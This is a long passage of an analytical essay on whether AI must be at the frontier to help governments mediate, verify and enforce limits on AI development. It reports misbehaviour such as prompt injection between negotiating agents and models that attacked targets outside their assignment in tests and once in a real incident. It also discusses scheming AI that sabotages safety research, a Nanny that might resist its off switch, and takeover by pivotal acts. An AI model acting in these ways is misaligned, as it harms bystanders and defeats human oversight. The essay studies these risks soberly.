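The best-known experiment on AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). More than 5,000 people in the UK took part. Working in small groups, they wrote their opinions on public policy questions. The system then drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the winner of a simulated vote. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

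Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. However, the human mediators were other participants, so the result does not show that the system could beat a professional. The system also could not check facts. Still, the language model it used was old in 2024, which suggests that this kind of mediation does not need a frontier model.

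Governments are harder to mediate between than members of the public because they have more at stake, conceal what they would accept, and have to keep the agreement afterwards. A later experiment came closer to this kind of bargaining. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents tended to do better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. Some entrants also used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message to make the other side's model misbehave. A delegation that let a model negotiate for it would have to expect similar attacks.

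It would be safer for a delegation to use the model privately to search for possible packages. For example, parties might disagree about how long a pause should last. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive today. On that view, even a well-run pause should last a few years at most, because people die each year whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and thinks a considerably longer delay could be worthwhile. A model could suggest a short pause that the parties extend only if safety research is still making enough progress. People on both sides might accept that, even though no model can settle their disagreement.

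Negotiators can also trade across subjects. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so the same officials deal with both tariffs and AI. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the two governments to start with something easier than AI or chips, such as farm trade, partly because success there could build trust. A model could compare thousands of possible deals across these subjects if officials told it honestly what they wanted.

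### Drafting commitments, and the US–China dialogue

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither contains much that can be checked. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

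Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger use of the channel. He added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then both would need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

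A current language model could turn this into a draft rule in minutes. The rule might require a government to notify a named office within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent developed in its territory had broken into a computer system in the other country. The model could then look for cases the rule does not cover, such as an American agent attacking a Chinese company's servers in Singapore, or a company hiding the incident from its own government. This work is useful, but it does not require a more advanced model, and the channel lacks rules because the governments have not agreed on them.

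Events in November added little to the text. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover testing of advanced models and communication about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks.

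On his return, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, was more specific about military AI, saying that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in every major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it would not limit AI development in any case. The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

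The dialogue is only a few months old, and the parties may have wanted to start with something modest. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still expects talks to help each government understand the risks and to build some confidence. In the two-country example, that could raise *q*.

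Even a precise limit can fail if the agreement does not specify who rules on whether a training run broke it and who decides when it is safe to raise it. Carlsmith explains why the second decision is especially difficult between rivals. A domestic regulator can read a company's safety case (the evidence that its next system will be safe) without revealing the company's secrets. If an international body reviewed American safety cases, the United States would expect any Chinese staff to pass American secrets to Beijing. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted evaluation as a possible way around this, but does not claim to have a solution.

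A drafting tool that omits decision procedures should therefore worry a buyer. Two delegations will approve a text more easily when the most contentious clauses are missing, so a developer who trains a mediator to maximise approval may inadvertently teach it to leave those clauses out. To test a draft, the delegations could give it to people who play the two governments in a simulated dispute, and keep revising it if the players cannot work out who decides.

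### Explaining the risks

If a government would race even against a rival it trusted, the other work can't matter until that government changes its view of the danger. AI systems are now very persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK, across 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both gains were larger than the gain from using a bigger model. A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

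This is strong evidence that models can influence ordinary people, but much weaker evidence that they can influence presidents, who have advisers, voters and donors to answer to. Persuasion also doesn't favour restraint, because a company that opposes limits can use the same models to argue that the dangers are exaggerated, and may have more money to spend on the models than supporters of limits do.

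In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer that rewards a tool for changing officials' minds but presents it as a source of information is misleading them, which would be a serious failure even if the tool persuaded them of something true. A government that discovered this would have good reason to distrust the tool's forecasts and drafts as well. A developer can guard against this by testing whether officials understand the evidence better after using the tool, including the evidence against restraint, instead of measuring how many come to support a pause. Each government should also be able to see what the tool tells the other.

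Some of the disagreement is over how to respond to AI's dangers rather than whether they exist. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" but also says that people have to be careful with it, according to VOA. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, The Straits Times reported. A government can therefore take the danger seriously and still conclude that it should go faster. To change that government's mind, an adviser would have to show that the country's lead makes it less safe than the government believes, which a general warning about superintelligence would not do.

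### Whether better AI can solve a political problem

Carlsmith calls capability restraint "an especially political problem" compared with technical alignment research, because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. He thinks this plausibly makes it harder to advance with large amounts of AI labour. AI researchers could run many experiments at once, but an agreement between two countries would still need both presidents to sign it, however many AI negotiators worked on it.

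He also thinks that AI may change which forms of restraint are feasible, and that it is at least "a source of variance". The two views are compatible. Better terms and earlier warning of cheating can make a deal possible between governments that already want one but do not trust each other enough. In the example, they lower the necessary confidence from 72% to 48%, which would change the decision of a government that is 60% confident. They would not change the decision of a government that sees little danger. So far the US–China dialogue seems to lack political will more than analysis, since officials could fill its most obvious gaps with the models they already have, or without any.

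Premise 1, that the work needs frontier AI, is therefore mostly false for coordination. The best argument for the premise is that a delegation with a much stronger model than the other may find terms that look fair but favour its own side, and the weaker delegation may refuse to sign anything it cannot fully analyse. But training a still stronger model for one side would make this worse. It would be cheaper to give both delegations the same existing model, if they could agree on one that neither suspects of favouring the other side.

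## Enforcement: how capable an AI must be to help stop a violator

An agreement with good terms and honest inspectors can still fail if nobody can stop a party that breaks it. A government that catches a violator might withdraw its licence, cut off its supply of chips, rely on hardware that blocks unapproved work, or attack its computers. The most ambitious proposals would leave all enforcement to one AI system that polices the world.

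| Means of enforcement | AI it needs | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Licence withdrawal and sanctions | None | Legal authority or economic leverage |
| Cutting off chips | None | Control of the supply chain |
| Chips that refuse unapproved work | None in the finished chip | Secure hardware, installed in advance |
| Cyber operations against a well-defended project | Probably at the frontier | Legal authority, and tools that hit only the target |
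| One system that polices the world | Beyond anything that exists | Worldwide consent or overwhelming force |

### Licences, sanctions and chips

When the violator is a company, its own government can usually stop it by ordinary legal means. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this. He would make it illegal for a developer to proceed until a neutral body certifies that its system meets clear safety standards, and he compares this with the safety cases required for nuclear power and commercial flight. Governments also ban some research outright, such as work on biological weapons, and he thinks a serious effort to enforce such a ban is generally a strong deterrent. Illegal AI development would be more tempting than such research because it could be so profitable. But revoking a developer's licence takes a law and police to enforce it, and a better language model would add little to either.

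A government can't revoke a foreign company's licence, but it can block sales to that company. The most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If the governments that control this supply chain act together, a violator will struggle to get new chips, and enforcing this takes diplomats and customs officers rather than AI.

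A cut-off leaves the violator with the chips it already has, and better algorithms make those chips more useful every year. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to catch up with a leader that has paused, and a project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the first project might take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. Progress would probably slow during a real pause, because fewer people would work on algorithms, with less compute for experiments, but AI that automates research could speed it up again. A cut-off therefore gains time but doesn't end the violation. To gain more, the enforcers would have to find and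 remove the remaining chips.

Hardware could stop some violations automatically. Carlsmith mentions proposals by Anthony Aguirre for chips that connect only to approved partners, have speed limits or meter their own use. For example, a metered chip might need a new digital permission after a certain number of calculations, and a regulator could stop a violator by withholding it. Checking the permission is routine cryptography. But these controls have to be in the chip before the violation starts. Older chips lack them, and a state with good engineers may be able to remove them from newer ones. AI could help people design better controls, but the finished chip would not need to contain AI.

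A state might still expel the inspectors, strip out the locks and carry on. Carlsmith thinks the threat of a cyber or physical attack may be needed as a backstop, and that the parties could agree to build their approved data centres in places that are easy to strike. An air force can destroy a data centre without frontier AI. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, long before AI could have helped much with either. But such attacks can start wars, possibly between nuclear powers. The main argument for using stronger AI in enforcement is that it might stop a violator with less violence.

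### The AI Nanny

The proposal to have one system do all the enforcing goes back at least to Goertzel (2011), who argued for it in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* from five premises. The first is that nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. The second is that as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and intelligence. The third is that people will become less able to monitor the technology and prevent disasters. The fourth is that an AI Nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that reliably brought about a good Singularity, futurists' term for runaway growth in machine intelligence. The fifth is that permanent or very long restraint would be undesirable, so the Nanny should eventually give up control.

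Goertzel wanted the Nanny's intelligence to be only "somewhat above the human level", but he suggested this might mean as far above people as people are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge force of robots. Its builders would give it fixed goals: to help abolish disease and scarcity, prevent technologies that threatened its other goals, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and refrain from rapidly changing its own intelligence. People would use the time to learn how to build a more intelligent AI, and the Nanny would hand over control to that AI within 200 years.

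Goertzel did not much like the idea. He called it "odious" and described his article as "a call to brains" rather than a call to arms. But he thought that people could build a Nanny in a couple of decades if they really tried, and that surveillance technology was advancing quickly anyway. Either the most powerful governments would cooperate to install the Nanny, or somebody would install it without asking permission. His journal paper, Goertzel (2012), *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, develops the idea in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the likeliest reason is that people, or human-level AIs, will have lost the motivation to create one. Building a Nanny would be one way of acting on that loss of motivation. The paper also considers a Nanny that prevents the Singularity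 forever, though the fifth premise of the original article counts against this.

Critics focused on the fourth premise, that a Nanny is easier to build. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in 2012 that making it safe would require most of what a safe superintelligence requires. Alexey Turchin, who has written several papers on the idea, accepts their point. His *Narrow AI Nanny* calls Goertzel's Nanny "still superintelligent" and hard to control.

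Goertzel had anticipated a stronger version of this criticism, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a friendly AI that improves itself. He found that implausible because the Nanny would not rewrite itself, so its builders would not have to ensure that its goals survived many rounds of self-improvement. That removes one problem, but the builders would still have to state the right goals, get the system to adopt them, and correct it if they had made a mistake. These tasks are hard. For example, one goal on Goertzel's list is to prevent any technology that threatens the Nanny's other goals, and the Nanny might treat an off switch as such a technology. Goertzel answered "Oops" to the question of what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw after the launch, and he conceded that specifying the goals was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

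His optimism also depended on how the AI was built. He expected advanced AI to have explicit goals written by its designers, and he thought that turning it into a Nanny might be harder if they understood its internal workings poorly. Current language models are closer to this poorly understood kind, since developers shape their behaviour by training and cannot edit a list of goals.

Even a safe Nanny would have the bootstrapping problem, since its builders would have to create superhuman AI to stop others from creating it. A commenter on the 2011 article pointed out that rivals would be building general AI at the same time, so the Nanny might not be the most powerful system when it was ready. Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* states the paradox that powerful AI cannot be made safe, but only another AI can prevent its creation, so AI "must exist and non-exist simultaneously".

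### The argument that no weak pivotal act exists

A natural response is to look for something less powerful than a Nanny that would still do the job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that there is no such thing. His argument concerns pivotal acts. A pivotal act is a single action, usually imagined as done with advanced AI, that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's position on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, reasons roughly as follows:

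1. AI chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it as well.
2. A developer that builds only a weak, safe system does nothing to stop the others from building a dangerous one.
3. While few developers have such AI, one of them must therefore use it to stop the rest.
4. The others do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the developer trying to stop them. If people could stop them without stronger AI, they could do so now. The AI must therefore be able to do things that its builders could not have worked out for themselves.
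5. An AI that can do this is not safe just because it is weak. It could kill everyone or make itself more dangerous, and only its design prevents this, much as a nuclear core needs active control to keep it from melting down.

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models, probably with tiny machines that find them. He uses this example as a slight overestimate of how powerful an AI would need to be to prevent anyone else from destroying the world, and doesn't advocate actually burning GPUs.

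Yudkowsky adds two reasons why training will not solve the problem. Abilities generalise, so a developer cannot teach a system to drive red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones. And a developer can't let an AI practise a pivotal act by failing at it a thousand times, because other people would notice. The AI would have to learn in safe conditions and then behave well in dangerous ones it had never encountered. Yudkowsky would accept an AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

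If he is right, enforcement has no sweet spot where AI is useful but not yet dangerous. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but also suggests that different kinds of safety work may have different sweet spots.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which assumes that the AI's builders have no government on their side. A developer that wants to stop its equals by force needs some extraordinary advantage. But a coalition of the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips would be stronger than any single company or small state, and it could stop most of them by the means already described. *AGI Ruin* allows that joint restraint could remove the time limit, but only if progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Yudkowsky evidently thought in 2022 that this would not happen. By 2025 he was putting more emphasis on politics. Carlsmith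 reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the Allied effort in the Second World War, which mobilised 60 to 80 million people, as an example of what humanity can do when it tries.

The fourth step also leaves out cost. People could in principle read every job in a data centre, but paying them to do it would be too expensive. A weak model can make some work of this kind affordable without being able to do anything that its builders don't understand. This would not stop a determined state, so it is not a counterexample to the claim about pivotal acts, but it does mean weak AI can add to what people can already do.

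### Many small acts and many institutions

Carlsmith thinks looking for one decisive act is misleading. Very many people and AI systems could each contribute some improvement, and the total might be enough even if none was dramatic. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall greatly. In enforcement, the improvements might include tighter export controls, faster inspections and chips that are harder to tamper with.

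Such improvements work well against violators who need other people's help, because each one makes it harder to find a supplier, a site or an employee who will keep quiet. They work less well against a large state that is willing to defy everyone else and makes its own chips, because even much better export controls don't affect a country that doesn't import. Carlsmith's reply therefore weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion for most violators, but not for the few that would be the most dangerous.

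Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected to pivotal acts for a different reason. He argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a developer does harm merely by planning to shut down its rivals by force, whether by hacking them, destroying their hardware or threatening them. If rivals learn of the plan, for instance from employees who change jobs, they will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and will race harder to build powerful AI first. The developer would also have to recruit people comfortable with attacking outsiders, who may come to distrust one another. If they obtained a powerful tool, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them.

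These harms are easy to miss because they start before the tool exists. In the inequality *p* × *G* > *C*, they add to *C*, the time lost by building the system, even if the project never succeeds. For example, a company might speed up the race as soon as it announced a plan to build an AI for disabling other companies' data centres.

Critch also thinks the argument for pivotal acts makes a plain mistake in assuming that the developer must do everything itself. Long before a developer has AI that could disable its rivals, he argues, it will have AI that can surprise people. It can show this AI to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can then help regulate the technology. Critch does want humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to build the means of doing so.

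A commenter replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that people favour pivotal acts because they don't expect institutions to listen. Events in 2026 give some support to both Critch and the commenter. More than a thousand insiders were alarmed enough by AI to ask the US government for help with pacing, as Critch might have predicted, but the president still opposes binding rules.

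Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but proposes to reach the same result through many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Different states and companies would design, build and install the parts. He thinks this would alarm people less than one laboratory doing it alone, and would be safer because the change would be gradual.

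In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another commenter wondered how often the system would fire by mistake, and whether an American device would fire at a suspected rogue AI in Russia or China. A third suspected that software complex enough to recognise rogue AI would also be complex enough for the AI to hack.

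Critch's proposal would spread out the power to build and control the system, which matters a great deal, but it would hardly reduce the capability the system needs. However many institutions build it, the system has to recognise a rogue AI and act before the AI can evade it.

Turchin tries to lower the capability needed instead. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, he proposes building a Nanny from narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks but has no general intelligence. Whoever controls it would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every rival, then use that advantage to monitor and control the world closely enough that nobody could create superintelligence. Turchin's paper on human uploads suggests that a group of people assisted by narrow AI, perhaps inside an organisation like the US National Security Agency, is most likely to manage this.

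Turchin's version avoids much of the technical problem of controlling the Nanny, because people would make the decisions and there would be no superhuman system whose goals they had to get right. But it makes the political problem worse. Its first stage requires one country to overpower states that have nuclear weapons and narrow AI of their own. If those states saw this coming, they would have strong reasons to race or to attack first. Success would also leave a few officials with more power than any government has ever had. Carlsmith's central worries about restraint include this kind of outcome, in which a coalition or a single country, even a democratic one, enforces restraint through AI-powered military dominance.

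### Cyber operations and mutual sabotage

Cyber operations require a much less capable AI than a Nanny, and states already carry them out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a system of deterrence based on them, called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would watch its rivals' leading AI projects. If a project came close to giving one state dominance, the others would sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks. Because every state would expect this, none would gain much by rushing.

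The proposal's great advantage is that no one has to sign an agreement. Carlsmith thinks it could emerge naturally from the rivalry between states. But at first glance it seems "dangerously unstable" to him, partly because it only works while states can't defend their projects.

Whether sabotage can stop a project depends heavily on the project's defences. Suppose a project takes a year, and a rival tries to sabotage it once a quarter. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of ending the project, only about 6% of such projects will finish. If better security cuts the chance to 10%, about 66% will finish. A government that expects its rival's defences to improve therefore has a reason to attack now. Carlsmith notes that using AI to improve the world's cybersecurity would make it harder for rogue AIs to steal computing power or copy themselves, but would also make sabotage less effective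 as a deterrent.

This dependence on the other side's defences makes cyber operations different from simpler means of enforcement. When the violator gets a better model, a customs officer needs no further authorisation to block a shipment, but an enforcer attacking the violator's systems may need a better model too. Premise 1 therefore becomes plausible here, because an enforcer whose AI is well behind the violator's is likely to fail against a well-defended project.

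The models of 2026 are capable enough to matter for enforcement, judging by their developers' ratings. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model with "High" cyber capability. In September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the higher "Critical" level. These ratings are OpenAI's own judgements, and ratings of this kind do not show that a model could disable a secret project run by a competent state.

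Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, give an enforcer more reason to worry. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's agents also behaved this way outside a simulation in July, when they attacked Hugging Face.

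For enforcement, staying within the assignment is at least as important as skill. A state that attacks a covert project and accidentally disables a hospital harms innocent people and may give the violator's government a reason to retaliate. A model that strays from its assignment in more than a quarter of simulated runs is unfit for this work, however good it is at breaking into computers. Training a more capable model won't necessarily help. The later model went out of scope more often than the earlier one, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Carlsmith calls military enforcement by AI one of the scariest uses of AI for safety.

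### When developers restrict the enforcing tool

The abilities that would help an enforcer would also help criminals, so developers have begun to restrict them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access, with looser safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

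This is a useful precedent for enforcement because it controls who can use a capability that already exists. An agency that needed a powerful cyber model could ask a developer for access to an existing model with fewer safeguards, rather than train a new one or have one trained. The conditions of access might include named users, approved targets and records that outsiders can inspect. This would require little extra development, although each additional user would be another person whose access could be stolen.

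Under vetted access, the developer decides who can use the tool, but an enforcement agency may one day need to act against that developer. The company could withdraw the tool when the agency needs it, or its government could order it to. An international agency would be in a weaker position still, since the US government is unlikely to let an American company supply a cyber weapon to a body with Chinese staff. Vetted access therefore works much better for a government acting against a violator elsewhere, with the developer's cooperation, than for an agency that must treat every party alike.

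Premise 1 is therefore false for licences, sanctions, chip cut-offs and locked hardware, but becomes true when the enforcer wants to use cyber operations against a project with strong defences. The capability the enforcer needs then depends on when it finds the project. If inspectors find the project before it has trained a model beyond the permitted frontier, a current frontier model may be enough. If they find it later, the enforcer would also need a model beyond that frontier, and would have to start building it when the violator already had one. It is usually better to invest in finding the project sooner, which needs much less capable AI.

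## Whether restraint support needs less capability than alignment research

Finding a covert project takes much less capable AI than disabling a well-defended one. Restraint support in general and automated alignment research may also require different levels of capability. If AI becomes useful for limiting AI development first, governments could use it to gain time for alignment research. If it becomes useful for alignment research first, anyone building AI to support limits has to make it more capable than alignment research requires, which strengthens the bootstrapping objection.

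### The sweet spot for each kind of work

Carlsmith's sweet spot begins where AI becomes capable enough to improve safety greatly and ends where it could disempower humanity despite the safeguards in place. If people can hold development back for only a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for spending that time in the sweet spot. Pausing earlier gets less useful work out of AI, and pausing later means working with systems that could take over.

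Better safeguards raise the level of capability that people can use safely. For example, if stronger computer security prevents an AI from copying itself to outside machines, people can safely use a somewhat more capable system. The minimum capability needed depends on the job. Carlsmith suggests that AI may help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires, but he does not argue for this.

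He also lists ways the sweet spot could fail to help. AI might become able to take over before it becomes very useful, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's argument about pivotal acts implies. Developers might pass through the sweet spot too quickly to benefit, or fail to get good work out of systems capable of it. If restraint support needs less capability than alignment research, people would have longer to use it and could slow AI development before reaching the upper edge of the sweet spot.

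The discussion so far treats capability as a single scale. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay accepted that simplification for a toy model, but pointed out that safety depends on much more than capability. Usefulness does too, since a model may write excellent code and still misread satellite photographs. Comparing particular tasks is therefore more informative.

### Five differences between the tasks

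Much monitoring consists of short, repetitive tasks. An analyst who searches 100,000 satellite images for data centres repeats the same task 100,000 times, and a mistake about one image does not affect the next. Research steps build on each other, so an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. Real projects do not have to fail this often, because researchers can go back and correct their mistakes, but a model can do the same only if it notices them.

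The most ambitious goal for alignment research is AI that safely does all the field's intellectual work at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) in the fifth essay of his series. He notes that such a system may be hard to train because the field is young, with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Monitoring also lacks training examples. Nobody has yet broken an international agreement on AI development, so developers would have to invent violations to train a model on.

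If a model reports an undeclared data centre, an inspector can visit the site to check. Alignment research is often much harder to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They think alignment research contains many of these, because developers cannot put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Developers have to interpret indirect evidence instead, such as the results of honesty tests.

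They then have to combine the evidence, and shared mistakes weaken the combined evidence just as they weaken an inspector's checks. If three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand times. A 5% chance that they all rest on the same false assumption makes this about fifty times as likely. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, since copies of one model share the same training. Developers also train models to satisfy human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers overlook. All of this can happen even if no model is trying to deceive anyone.

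Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical alignment research, which tests ideas by experiment. He thinks people can evaluate it roughly as well as they evaluate other science. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because people check it mainly by thinking about it. He hopes that automating the empirical work will produce better methods for checking the conceptual work.

Monitoring can also be hard to check. An inspectorate that finds nothing cannot tell whether everyone is complying or it has missed a covert project. It can test itself by having a friendly government hide some chips and seeing whether its inspectors find them. Alignment researchers run a similar test when they train a flaw into a model and see whether their methods detect it. But chips hidden for an exercise closely resemble chips hidden by a violator, while a flaw planted in a current model may be quite unlike a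 flaw in a much more capable system.

Restraint support has the disadvantage of facing opponents who can adapt. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ways a developer could evade on-site inspections, including concealing its code and doing the work in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. If inspectors learn to detect one trick, a violator can switch to another. Alignment researchers usually have no such opponent, unless the AI they are studying or using is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. Carlsmith worries that a scheming AI would sabotage safety research while doing other work well. If limits on AI would obstruct its aims, it would have a motive to sabotage restraint support too.

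Some kinds of restraint support need less autonomy and access than alignment research does. A model that reads satellite images needs only the images, and a model that drafts treaties writes text that people can reject. An automated alignment researcher has to write and run code and train other models. Other kinds of restraint support, such as cyber enforcement, need more access because the model has to act inside someone else's computers.

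Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends that people who hand safety work over to AI use systems only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less able to seize power. Redwood Research includes buying time among the jobs to hand over, which could mean coordinating with foreign rivals, sabotaging them or arguing for policies. But an AI that decides for itself when to negotiate and when to sabotage needs very good judgement about unprecedented situations. Restraint support is therefore likely to need less capability than alignment research only if people keep making the strategic decisions.

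Deception could do more harm in alignment research than in restraint support. If a monitoring model reports a data centre that doesn't exist, inspectors waste a visit, and if it hides a real one, other evidence may still reveal it. A deceptive model doing alignment research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, each approved model helps to assess the next, so one bad assessment could corrupt all the later ones.

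### A comparison of six tasks

In the table below, "high" means a task is demanding in that respect and "low" means it is not. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Alignment research has two rows because its empirical and conceptual parts differ so much.

| Task | Length and novelty | Difficulty of checking | Adapting opponent | Autonomy and access | Harm from deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
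| Satellite analysis | Low: every image raises the same question | Low: inspectors can visit | Medium: builders can disguise a site | Low: images only | Medium: other evidence may reveal a hidden site |
| Confidential inspection | Medium: unfamiliar code, but a fixed question | Medium: outsiders cannot reread the secret files | High: the violator may have written the files | Medium: reads secrets, but gives a short answer | High: a false all-clear protects a violator |
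| Treaty drafting | Medium: short texts about new problems | Medium: lawyers can read every clause but may miss a loophole | Medium: the other side looks for loopholes | Low: people decide what to sign | Medium: a planted loophole could favour one side |
| Verification hardware research | High: long projects on new designs | Medium: attackers can test prototypes but may miss a flaw | High: states may attack the device for years | Medium: design tools and test equipment | High: one hidden flaw could affect every device |
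| Cyber enforcement | High: long operations in unfamiliar systems | Medium: damage may be visible, but hidden backups may survive | High: defenders repair and respond | High: acts inside other people's computers | High: could hit the wrong target |
| Alignment research, empirical | Medium: many short experiments | Medium: tests exist, but cover only known problems | Low: usually none | High: trains models and runs code | High: developers may trust a flawed fix |
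| Alignment research, conceptual | High: open questions with no agreed method | High: experts disagree about good work | Low: none, unless the AI is scheming | Medium: can produce arguments for people to read | High: developers may trust a false argument |

Satellite analysis is the clearest case of restraint support that needs less capability than alignment research. Treaty drafting also looks easier than conceptual research, mainly because people can read a whole treaty before they sign it. But hardware research and cyber enforcement are at least as demanding as empirical alignment research in almost every respect. A proposal to "help with verification" could involve the easiest work in the table or some of the hardest.

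### What AI systems did in research in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user instead of telling the truth) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). The project came partly from Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8.

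For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

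(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement they achieved across three to five tests. For example, a method that achieved 50% of the possible improvement on one test and 8% on another would score √(0.50 × 0.08) = 20%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing only the easiest part of a problem.

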